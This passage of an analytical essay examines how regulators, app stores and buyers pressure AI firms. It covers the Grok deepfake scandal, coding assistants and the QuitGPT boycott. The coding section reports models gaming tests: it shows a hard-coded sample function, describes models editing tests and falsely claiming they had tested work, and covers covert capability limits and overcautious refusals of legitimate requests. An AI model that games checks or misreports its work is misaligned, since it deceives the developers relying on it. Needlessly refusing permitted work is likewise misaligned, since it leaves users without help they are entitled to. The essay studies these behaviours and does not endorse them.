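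| January 8 | In the same week, the Commission orders X to preserve its documents on Grok | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users |
| January 9 | Ofcom's deadline for X to explain itself | X answers by the deadline |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| January 14 | | xAI restricts image editing for all users of Grok on X |
| January, exact dates undisclosed | Apple rejects updates and threatens to remove the Grok app | xAI revises the app until Apple approves it |

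Public anger alone had not led Musk to act by January 5. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reported that a Commission spokesman said of Grok's "spicy" mode that day, "This is not spicy. This is illegal." The first restriction followed three days later, while traffic was at a record high and Ofcom's deadline was a day away. It sharply reduced the number of images but left a harmful function available to subscribers. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics called the measure "insulting" and "not effective".

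X announced the second restriction two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, saying it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) linked the new limits to concerns among regulators around the world. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its case open. Its powers include fines of up to 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, as Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*.

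xAI said that it blocked the creation of such images in places where they are illegal, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). This is further evidence of legal pressure. A company trying to avoid prosecution would limit the block to those places, but one trying to reassure disgusted customers would have little reason to, since people elsewhere can dislike the same images.

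The press and the victims still mattered. Regulators cited public reports when they intervened, and journalists kept checking whether the new limits worked. The law followed complaints, as it did in Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, but the people complaining about Grok were often not xAI's customers.

Legal pressure led to changes without a verdict. Ofcom's case was still open in October 2026, when Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. That month, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported new restrictions on the separate Grok service. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had blocked British users from making or viewing pornography on it and had stopped its companion chatbots, including "Ani", from having sexually explicit conversations. The measures again applied to Britain, where the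 regulator was active.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that the European Commission had not reached a decision by December either. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. None of the three annual reports X had filed treated Grok as a risk, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A new European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect while Vergnolle was writing, and she asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. If the investigations end without consequences, other companies may conclude that they can benefit from a month of record traffic and wait until a regulator contacts them to make changes.

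Vergnolle also cites a *Le Monde* report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of having encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. If this unproven suspicion is correct, the outrage would have been commercially useful, contrary to the usual assumption that a scandal costs a company money.

### Apple's private threat

Besides users, a company like xAI needs app stores to distribute its products, advertisers to pay for space on X, payment firms to collect subscriptions, and businesses to buy its services. Any of them could punish conduct that users enjoy, so record traffic alone does not prove that the market failed.

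Apple's actions provide the best support for this argument. In a January 30 letter to three American senators, Apple said it had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It found that both apps violated its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. Apple rejected the first update because it did not go far enough. After another round of review, it accepted that X had largely fixed its problems, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. Apple approved a later version of Grok. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes the letter, which NBC News had obtained.

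This pressure probably did more to improve the separate app than regulators' early work did. When Conger and her colleagues published their count on January 22, the restrictions on X still did not apply to Grok's app or website. Eight days later, Apple told the senators that the app had "substantially improved". Apple's threat of removal was far more serious than the loss of a single user's subscription, because it would have cut Grok off from new iPhone customers in the month it first reached the App Store's top ten.

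Apple had its own rules and reputation to protect, but it was also under pressure from lawmakers, who asked why it had not applied those rules. In January, Senator Wyden's office published a letter from senators urging Apple and Google to remove both apps. They warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, "in public and in court", that app stores are safer than downloading software directly. It is much less clear what Google did in its own store.

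Apple's intervention did not end the problem. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* summarizes an NBC investigation from April, which found far fewer images than in January but documented dozens of new cases over a month. Because Apple had made its threat privately, outsiders could not judge at the time what it had required. In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined a coalition of 55 groups that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. The coalition said the two stores still offered, and profited from, dozens of apps for making such images.

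As far as is known, this kind of oversight contributed even less in Character.AI's case. For well over a year, while Setzer and other teenagers were using the app, it was rated as suitable for 12-year-olds.

### Advertisers, payment firms and large buyers

SpaceX, which combined with xAI in 2026, warned in a filing for its planned public share sale that Grok's more provocative modes could lead to "user or advertiser backlash" and limit distribution through certain partners, PC Gamer reported. Lawyers routinely include many possible risks in a share prospectus, whether or not they are likely to occur. X's advertising revenue was already in decline, and no major advertiser is publicly known to have left because of the images.

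When X limited the tool to subscribers on January 8, payment firms gained an unusual opportunity to put pressure on X, because people still using the tool there needed a company to process their payments. There is no public sign that a payment firm cut X off. British law offers a way to compel reluctant firms. In the most serious cases, Mann notes, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a platform. Their withdrawal can put great pressure on the platform, but they would be acting on a court order rather than by choice.

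Large buyers did avoid Grok, though not clearly because of the images. The Next Web's *Grok's federal stall is undercutting SpaceX's IPO growth story* reports that few American agencies had adopted Grok by May 2026, despite a government agreement that offered it for 42 cents per agency. The campaign group Public Citizen had twice petitioned the government to suspend its use, citing inaccurate, racist and antisemitic output. Yet the Defense Department gave Grok access to classified systems despite other agencies' concerns. Businesses were also slow to adopt it, while interest in Claude and Gemini grew, but a business could reject Grok for writing less reliable code without considering the images of women.

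Anthropic, one of Grok's direct competitors, soon agreed to pay xAI's owner $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 to rent the data center where xAI had trained Grok. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times xAI's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. The deal was for computing power, which was scarce, and does not imply that Anthropic approved of Grok. It does show that a scandal over one product may have little effect on a company that has something else its partners need.

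Investors would mind a scandal if they expected it to reduce profits, and the losses SpaceX described to them were largely legal. The company warned that it could lose access to markets because of the inquiries into Grok's images, The Star reported. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. That equals about 16% of xAI's 2025 revenue, but only 0.025% of the $2 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking. Musk kept the permissive approach to adult content, saying in March that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine," xAI's image and video generator.

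## Coding assistants that cheated on tests or refused work

Software developers can discipline an AI provider more easily than teenagers attached to a chatbot or people shown in altered photographs. They can run the code an assistant writes and see whether it works. They keep the code in their own files, so they can switch from Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, to OpenAI's Codex within a day. Many pay by use, so the provider loses revenue as soon as they send work elsewhere. Anthropic gave these buyers two reasons to complain, first with a model that cheated on tests and later with one that refused legitimate requests.

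### Code that passes the test and does nothing else

Developers check a program with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose a shop wants a function that calculates a delivery charge from a parcel's weight in kilograms and its distance in kilometers. The shop has two tests: 2 kg over 100 km should cost $7, and 5 kg over 300 km should cost $16. An assistant that cannot work out the formula could write this:

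```
def delivery_charge(weight, distance):
    if weight == 2 and distance == 100:
        return 7
    if weight == 5 and distance == 300:
        return 16
    return 0
```

Both tests pass, and every other parcel travels free.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, sometimes cheated to make its code pass tests. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, it usually did this after trying several general solutions that failed. Most often it wrote code that simply returned the values the tests expected, but it also edited tests to match its code's output. It often left a comment in the code marking the special case.

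Anthropic traced the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, where the model found a way to earn reward without doing the task as intended. If a model earns reward when its code passes the tests, a fake solution that passes earns as much as a real one. Rewarding GPT-4o for thumbs-up clicks had a similar effect.

People who tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release did not notice the cheating, because it was rare in normal use and mostly appeared after repeated failures. Anthropic found it by running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on records of the model's training. The company reduced the problem before the launch, when no paying customer could yet have complained about it, and described what remained in the system card.

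### How much less the next models cheated

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it advertised that both were 65% less likely to take shortcuts and loopholes, according to the news report *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI models are better at coding and reasoning*. The models' system card reports an average reduction of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

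Those averages combine several measurements. Anthropic picked difficult coding problems on which the older model had tended to cheat, and judged the solutions with a classifier and with tests hidden from the models. It also wrote tasks that the models could not complete honestly, because of a faulty test or a missing component, and gave them to the models with and without an instruction not to cheat. It also tracked cheating in two of its training environments.

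| Share of attempts with cheating | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult problems, judged by classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| Difficult problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to cheat | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

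In one impossible task, the models had to write a function to calculate integrals, but Anthropic had put a wrong answer in the last of the four tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, failed the faulty test and then hard-coded the answers to all four. It reported success and mentioned "special cases for the test examples" in a list of features. When the request didn't forbid hard-coding, Opus 4 also forced the faulty test to pass, but it told the user that the expected value appeared to be wrong. When told not to hard-code answers, Opus 4 kept its correct solution and reported the faulty test, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cheated.

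The size of the improvement depends on the measure. The classifier found about 80% less cheating by Opus 4 on the difficult problems, while failures on the hidden tests fell by less than half. Some of those failures may be honest mistakes rather than cheating. Anthropic first reported that Opus 4, when given the instruction, cheated on 5% of impossible tasks, but later corrected this to 19%. Averaging the corrected table gives the claimed 69% reduction for Sonnet 4, but only about 61% for Opus 4.

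To get this reduction, Anthropic made its training tasks harder to cheat on, adjusted the reward signal and matched the instructions to what the signal rewarded. It also improved its classifiers and trained human reviewers to recognize reward hacking.

Competition probably gave Anthropic a reason to reduce the cheating. The company advertised the reduction alongside benchmark results against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, so it evidently expected buyers to care. Developers had alternatives even in February, when *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* reported a ranking that put Google's Gemini Pro 2.0 only slightly behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet among models without extended reasoning. They could also stay with Anthropic and go back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cheated less. But there is no public evidence that lost customers forced the correction, and Anthropic was working on the problem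 before buyers had seen it.

The problem persisted into 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on impossible coding problems for two models:

| Model | Plain request | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

According to the summary, Mythos Preview's rates are lower than those of all previous models. Sonnet 4 had cheated only 7% of the time when told not to, so Anthropic has probably changed the test since 2025, and the two sets of figures should not be read as one trend. The figures also do not show how often the models cheat in everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution. Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably prevent it. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6% of the time when told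 not to and 24.0% of the time without that instruction.

Later models have also misreported their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one case in which Claude falsely claimed to have tested work from end to end, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. These two cases do not show how often this happens, but both involve checks that a buyer would rely on to find faulty code.

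### The reaction to Fable 5's limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which the company offers only to selected partners, but adds classifiers to prevent misuse. These check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model, and for work that would speed up frontier AI development. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

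At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 respond to requests about frontier AI development with deliberately weakened help, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Criticism began within hours, both from Anthropic's opponents and from safety experts who usually sided with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage".

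About a day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make these limits visible. It now sends flagged requests about AI development to an Opus model, as it does with flagged requests in the other categories. Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely, and Anthropic did not.

Few of the critics could have discovered the weakened answers by using the model. They learned of them from a paragraph in a 319-page system card. Buyers can punish a fault they cannot detect if the provider discloses it. The episode gives companies a reason to avoid hidden limits, but also a reason not to disclose any they have, since a provider that had kept quiet would have avoided the outcry.

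The visible safeguards drew complaints for blocking harmless work. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, acknowledged that the model would initially block some benign requests.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the independent evaluation firm Vals AI ran its tests with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused, then recalculated the scores with each refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The refusals therefore mattered little to a typical buyer, but a great deal to one whose work resembled what the classifiers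 were designed to detect.

The classifiers appear to have caused more of the needless refusals than the model itself did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for 61 sensitive but permitted coding requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 helped 99.64% of the time without the additional safeguards that customers may encounter. Anthropic could therefore loosen Fable 5's restrictions without retraining the model, so they are much easier to change than a tendency to cheat.

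### Separating refusals from other reasons to leave

OpenAI's Codex was a realistic alternative for developers whose requests Fable 5 refused. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of tasks, while Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 answered itself. The public evidence of complaints is much stronger than the evidence of customers leaving, and there is no reliable public count of developers who moved work to Codex because of the refusals.

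Developers had other complaints that month. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* (2026) describes a forum full of questions about the new model within 48 hours of its release. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 and used up subscribers' allowances roughly twice as fast. Some users asked why their sessions kept "silently switching models", so Anthropic's notices had evidently not made the change clear to everyone. A developer who moved to Codex might have wanted fewer refusals, a lower bill or a more predictable tool.

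Days after the launch, the American government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a statement that Willison copied on June 13, the company said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. *When is Fable coming back?* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1. The suspension made any count of departures even harder to interpret. Everyone who had used Fable 5 had to use something else, including customers who had never had a request refused, so a drop in its use during those weeks would not show what they thought of its safeguards.

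Anthropic kept its safeguards despite the complaints. AInauten's *Fable 5 kehrt mit strengeren Filtern und Opus-Fallback zurück* reports that the model returned with stricter filters, which could also interrupt legitimate debugging. When Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, it kept Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards with one change: users could now look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked searching for them in compiled programs, a technique attackers use more often. The change gave defenders back a useful tool, but Anthropic does not say whether customers' complaints prompted it.

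Providers also competed on access and usage limits. In mid-July, Anthropic extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 and kept Claude Code's weekly limits 50% higher than usual. Willison observed that OpenAI seemed confident it would not need to restrict GPT-5.6 in the same way. A larger allowance might keep a buyer who is annoyed by refusals, even if the provider leaves the safeguard unchanged.

### Why refusals are easier to punish than cheating

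Developers object to whatever slows their work, whether it is a fault in the model or a precaution against misuse. Someone whose code fails in front of customers loses time, and so does a security specialist when a classifier sends a legitimate request to a weaker model. The specialist has reason to complain even if the classifier also prevents a serious attack on a stranger, because the specialist loses time without getting the benefit.

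Even an accurate safeguard can refuse mostly legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then blocks about 100 legitimate requests and 9 malicious ones, so 92% of its refusals are mistakes. The provider hears from the users it wrongly refused but gets no credit for the attacks it prevented. Customers' complaints can usefully push it to reduce false alarms, but they can also push it to drop the safeguard.

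Cheating is harder to punish, because it can make the product look better than it is. Two assistants might each properly solve 80 of 100 tasks, but one admits that it failed the remaining 20 while the other fakes them. A buyer who looks only at the tests sees 80 successes from the first and 100 from the second, and so chooses the one that cheated.

Checking the code changes this choice only if it catches enough of the fakes. Suppose the buyer catches a share *q* of them, and each caught fake cancels the value of *c* successes. The buyer counts an uncaught fake as a success, so the average apparent value of a fake is (1 − *q*) − *qc*, which is positive when *q* is less than 1/(1 + *c*). If a caught fake cancels four successes, the cheating assistant looks better as long as the buyer catches less than a fifth of its fakes. Real buyers may be less forgiving, since catching one fake would make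 many of them doubt the assistant's other work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed as this reasoning would predict. On Anthropic's internal tests, it made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in standard mode and 31% fewer in extended thinking mode. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* praised the decline as "excellent work". But the new model was also more prone to cheating. Anthropic had improved the behavior that buyers notice immediately, while a less visible one got worse. A single release cannot show that market pressure caused this.

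### How buyers can see more

Reading the code is the most direct way to find a fake solution. Anthropic advised developers to look for comments about particular tests, unexpected changes to test files, and long cycles of editing and retesting a single file. A glance at the delivery function above would expose it. Fakes are harder to spot when an assistant changes thousands of lines or leaves no comments, which are the easiest clue.

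Some shortcuts also look like sensible design. *Claude 4's Agency in Practice*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a trial in which Sonnet 4 added default summarizing behavior for when a call to an outside service failed. The tester did not want this and concluded that it required a developer's oversight. Code that silently substitutes something else when a service fails can appear to work, so a buyer has to know what should happen to recognize the fault.

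Hidden tests help because an assistant cannot write special cases for inputs it has not seen. The delivery function passes the shop's two tests but would fail a third for a 3 kg parcel. Someone must write the extra tests and keep them from the assistant, which takes time that the buyer hoped to save. Hidden tests can also miss cheating. On Anthropic's difficult problems, the classifier flagged 44% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions, but only 23% failed the hidden tests. For Sonnet 4, the classifier flagged 4%, while 12% failed the hidden tests. A buyer would do better to use both methods than either alone.

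Published evaluations let many buyers benefit from one investigation. Taucher (2025) recommended reading system cards on a forum for users of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable mathematical proofs, and pointed to the Claude 4 card's section on reward hacking. A developer who reads that section can add Anthropic's instruction against hard-coding to a request, or choose the model that cheats less, without having to discover the cheating first.

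A buyer who used Anthropic's original figures to choose between the Claude 4 models would have chosen the wrong one. In those figures, Opus 4 seemed to obey the instruction not to cheat more often than Sonnet 4, which had a reported cheating rate of 10%, but the corrected rates reverse that order. Anthropic also compared only its own models, so a developer could not use the comparison to judge whether Gemini or an OpenAI model would cheat less. An independent evaluator could run the same tasks on every provider's models and publish the results whenever a provider releases a new one.

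## The move from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026

Software developers routinely change models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that use of a typical model now peaks within four weeks of its launch. Events in February and March 2026 made it clearer whether other people can leave a provider as easily. A boycott called QuitGPT urged them to drop ChatGPT, and many installed Anthropic's Claude instead. They objected to OpenAI's conduct as a company, especially its president's political donations and its agreement to supply the Pentagon, rather than to the behavior of its models. The episode therefore tests whether users can leave, but it cannot show whether they would leave because a model had flattered or deceived them.

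### How QuitGPT began

The QuitGPT campaign started in early February, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc, a political fund that supports Donald Trump. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose coalition of activists and digital organizers created the campaign. They also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations, screened résumés with a tool built on ChatGPT. OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o that same month, but Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes the boycott as a political and ethical protest unrelated to that model.

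One complaint did concern the product. Futurism quotes the organizers as saying that ChatGPT "enables mental-health crises through sycophancy and dependence". But making ChatGPT less sycophantic would not have satisfied them. QuitGPT said on its website that it wanted to make an example of OpenAI so that other chief executives would think twice before working with Trump. It chose ChatGPT partly because it thought OpenAI was vulnerable, with a falling market share and heavy losses.

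The size of the boycott before the Pentagon deal is uncertain. The campaign claimed 700,000 commitments, while organizers reported a little over 17,000 sign-ups, and Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC* found no independent proof of mass cancellations. If 700,000 subscribers on the $20-a-month plan had left, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, compared with about $4 million if 17,000 had.

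### The Pentagon agreement

Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military but refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, demanded that the company allow Claude's use for "all lawful purposes". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the terms. Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out the company's technology within six months, and Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, on February 27, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement, worth up to $200 million, to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

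Customers could not easily tell whether OpenAI had accepted the terms Anthropic refused. Altman said the agreement contained the same core protections, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. He also said OpenAI would build a system the Pentagon could use within "laws and directives around autonomous weapons and surveillance", which sounds closer to Hegseth's "all lawful purposes" than to a ban. Many users accused Altman of opportunism without waiting for the details, because he had publicly supported Anthropic's position before taking the contract.

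A Reddit post titled "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" drew 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Other users wrote guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. On March 3, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

These users could choose a new provider unusually easily, because Anthropic had lost its contract after publicly refusing the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI had replaced it within hours. Someone who wants a less sycophantic assistant has no such signal to show which provider to choose. Claude was still an odd choice for anyone who objected to all military use of AI. Until recently, Anthropic had been the only company of its kind approved for classified military systems, where it worked with the defense contractor Palantir, and Amodei said it was still willing to serve the military within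 its limits.

### Four days of departures

The best numbers on the first days come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, February 28. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store that Saturday, and on Monday it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

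| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, February 27 | +14% | +37% |
| US downloads, February 28 | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, February 28 | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, March 1 | −5% | +8% |
| Worldwide daily users, March 2 | +3% | +10% |

A 295% jump in uninstalls can represent a small share of users, because few people delete an app on any given day. Suppose that one ChatGPT user in 1,000 does so on an ordinary day. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls ran at about three times their average for the previous month, so the app would have lost 1.2% of its users over those four days instead of 0.4%. Deleting an app also does not cancel a subscription.

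The number of people using ChatGPT fell much less than the uninstalls suggest. According to Lee, ChatGPT had 2% fewer daily American app users than in the previous week, and 17% fewer website visits. Both figures compare a Sunday with Monday, February 23, so the weekend may explain part of the fall in visits.

Claude had also begun rising in the App Store rankings before the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and that it entered the top ten afterward. Gemini's American downloads grew faster too, rising 9% a day at the end of February compared with a usual 2%, though its maker had no part in the dispute.

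QuitGPT's organizers claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part. According to Everything-PR, a public relations news site, that figure includes people who canceled, people who promised to stop and people who shared news of the boycott. It does not measure how many people left ChatGPT, since someone who reposted an appeal and kept paying would count.

### What OpenAI conceded

Altman defended the deal over the weekend. On Monday, March 2, he wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* reports that he planned to gather all employees the next day. He acknowledged that the technology was not ready for many uses and said OpenAI would work through the problems slowly with the Pentagon, using technical safeguards and other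 methods.

Altman promised to handle the contract more carefully but did not offer to give it up. In the remarks the newspaper reported, he did not credit users or employees with changing his mind, and he attributed the mistake to haste and poor communication. The article links his response to one-star reviews of ChatGPT, which rose 775% on Saturday and, according to the article, forced the company into damage control. The staff meeting suggests that he also had to persuade employees.

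Few subscriptions could have come up for renewal in three days, so OpenAI can't yet have known how much revenue the boycott would cost. But it could see uninstalls and bad reviews within hours, and fear that they would get worse may have hurried the apology. If so, departures and complaints worked together, much as Hirschman's theory predicts, but they produced only an admission and a promise to be careful.

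### After March

Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, said in April that OpenAI's active users had been "basically flat in the immediate aftermath" while Anthropic's "went way up". *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of mobile apps that he worked on, found that new models enlarged the whole market. McCarthy thinks the quarrel had the same effect by drawing new attention to AI assistants in general. The study measured shares of about 79% for ChatGPT, 12% for Gemini and under 1% for Claude, according to the university's Robert H. Smith School of Business.

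But because the companies differ so much in size, users moving from ChatGPT to Claude could have produced almost the same pattern. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%, while ChatGPT's 1% dip would have been hard to distinguish from normal weekly variation. New users arriving at ChatGPT could also have hidden a larger loss. Both explanations are probably partly right, and in either case OpenAI lost little traffic overall.

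*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a study of American card payments, found that the share of consumers paying Anthropic had grown in recent months, reaching 0.5% in April, while 2.4% were paying OpenAI. The boycott does not explain all of this growth, since the study also links a model release to a rapid rise in payments to Anthropic.

By June, many people had tried Claude without making it their main assistant. In Zou's survey, 34% of American AI users had used Claude in the past month, but only 7% relied on it for most of their tasks. That is about one in five Claude users, compared with two in three ChatGPT users. Claude did far better in programming, where it was the main tool for 33% of people who used AI to program.

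Claude lost some momentum over the summer. Asianet Newsable's *a16z report* summarizes a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which Claude was the third most visited AI service on the web, with nearly a billion visits a month. But the research firm YipitData found that Claude's average daily sessions on desktop computers fell in July and August. YipitData's sample of emailed receipts also showed Claude adding American subscribers more slowly and losing more of those it had. ChatGPT regained momentum after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and other products in July, and it still had three times as many paying American consumers as Claude.

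Anthropic may have driven some newcomers away. By April, demand had outgrown its computing capacity, and it had tightened usage limits and slowed service at peak hours. People who had left ChatGPT on principle could find that Claude stopped in the middle of a task.

OpenAI's count of paying customers shows no lasting damage. WKNO's *A handful of American households pay for AI* (2026) put OpenAI's subscribers at about 50 million in June, and the company told investors in November that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT. The two counts may not include the same plans, but even all 700,000 pledges would equal only 1.4% of the smaller one. These figures are totals, so some of the people who left in March may have left for good while others took their place.

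### How long subscribers stay

Paying customers regularly leave AI providers without a boycott. Egan and three other economists began with records of 174 million American consumers and 114 billion card transactions from January 2021 to April 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that they kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to be more confident that they were seeing the person's main card. That left 82 million people. They then looked for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

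Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% of subscribers were still subscribed a year later, a lower share than for many other subscription products. People switched providers more around major model releases. They also became less likely to pay for several services at once (multihoming) as each service became more capable.

People may pay for both ChatGPT and Claude because they value AI highly or because each service makes the other more useful. In the second case, neither company gains much by trying to displace its rival. Egan and colleagues estimated the two effects separately by following the same people over time. They found that consumers differ greatly in how much they want AI but much less in which provider they prefer. Consumers also increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so a provider that raised its price or fell behind in quality could expect to lose customers.

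CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank concluded from its own data that subscriptions are "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. This conflicts less with the economists' finding than the wording suggests. If the same share of subscribers cancels every month and subscriptions last seven months on average, one in seven cancels each month. After a year, (6/7)¹², or about 16%, remain, which is below even the economists' range.

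That calculation probably understates how long PNC's subscribers stay. The number of paying households had grown by about 155% in a year, so many subscriptions must have been new and still active when the bank measured them. The two sources also make different comparisons. PNC finds that subscribers stay longer than they used to, while Egan and colleagues compare AI with other kinds of subscription. And if PNC counts a household that replaced ChatGPT with Claude as still subscribed to AI, its average doesn't reflect the switching that the economists were looking for.

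| Source | People covered | Kind of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | Americans paying by card | Transactions to April 2026 | 20–45% still pay the same provider after a year |
| PNC Bank, in CBS News | US households paying for AI | Bank data | Average subscription of seven months |
| Zou | American AI users, paying or not | Survey, June 2026 | 80% have tried a second assistant; 43% split tasks between assistants |
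| YipitData, in Asianet Newsable | US consumers | Emailed receipts | More subscribers leaving Claude in July and August |

Zou's survey and the card records also give different estimates of how many Americans pay for ChatGPT. A quarter of the ChatGPT users in the survey bought their own plan. If half of Americans use AI and 86% of those use ChatGPT, about one American in nine would be paying for it, whereas the card records imply one in 42. Zou recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and weighted them by age and education, but people who take online surveys may be keener on software than others of the same age and education. The card data can miss customers who pay in another way, so a subscriber who changes payment method could look like one who left, which would make retention appear lower than it is.

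Card records leave out people who use ChatGPT for free, who make up more than 90% of its users worldwide. They also leave out people whose employers pay. A free user who loses interest can just stop opening the app. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and one of its four authors is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data. He says Fiserv did not direct the study.

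### What people leave behind

An assistant becomes more useful as it accumulates a person's history. WKNO interviewed Jim Arnold, who was preparing for a possible move from Los Angeles to Mexico and had made a version of ChatGPT called Francisco to teach him Spanish. He adjusted it to speak slowly and wait longer before replying, so he had time to find the right word. If Arnold switched to a rival, he could tell the new assistant that he was learning Spanish, but he would have to build and adjust the tutor again.

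Providers have a reason to make switching easier for people coming from a competitor. Anthropic had recently released a memory import feature, which lets new users transfer what another assistant has stored about them. Lee mentions the feature in connection with a rise in subscription spending in Claude's US app, which went up 28% on February 27 and 25% the next day. The spending figures don't show how many of these subscribers had imported anything.

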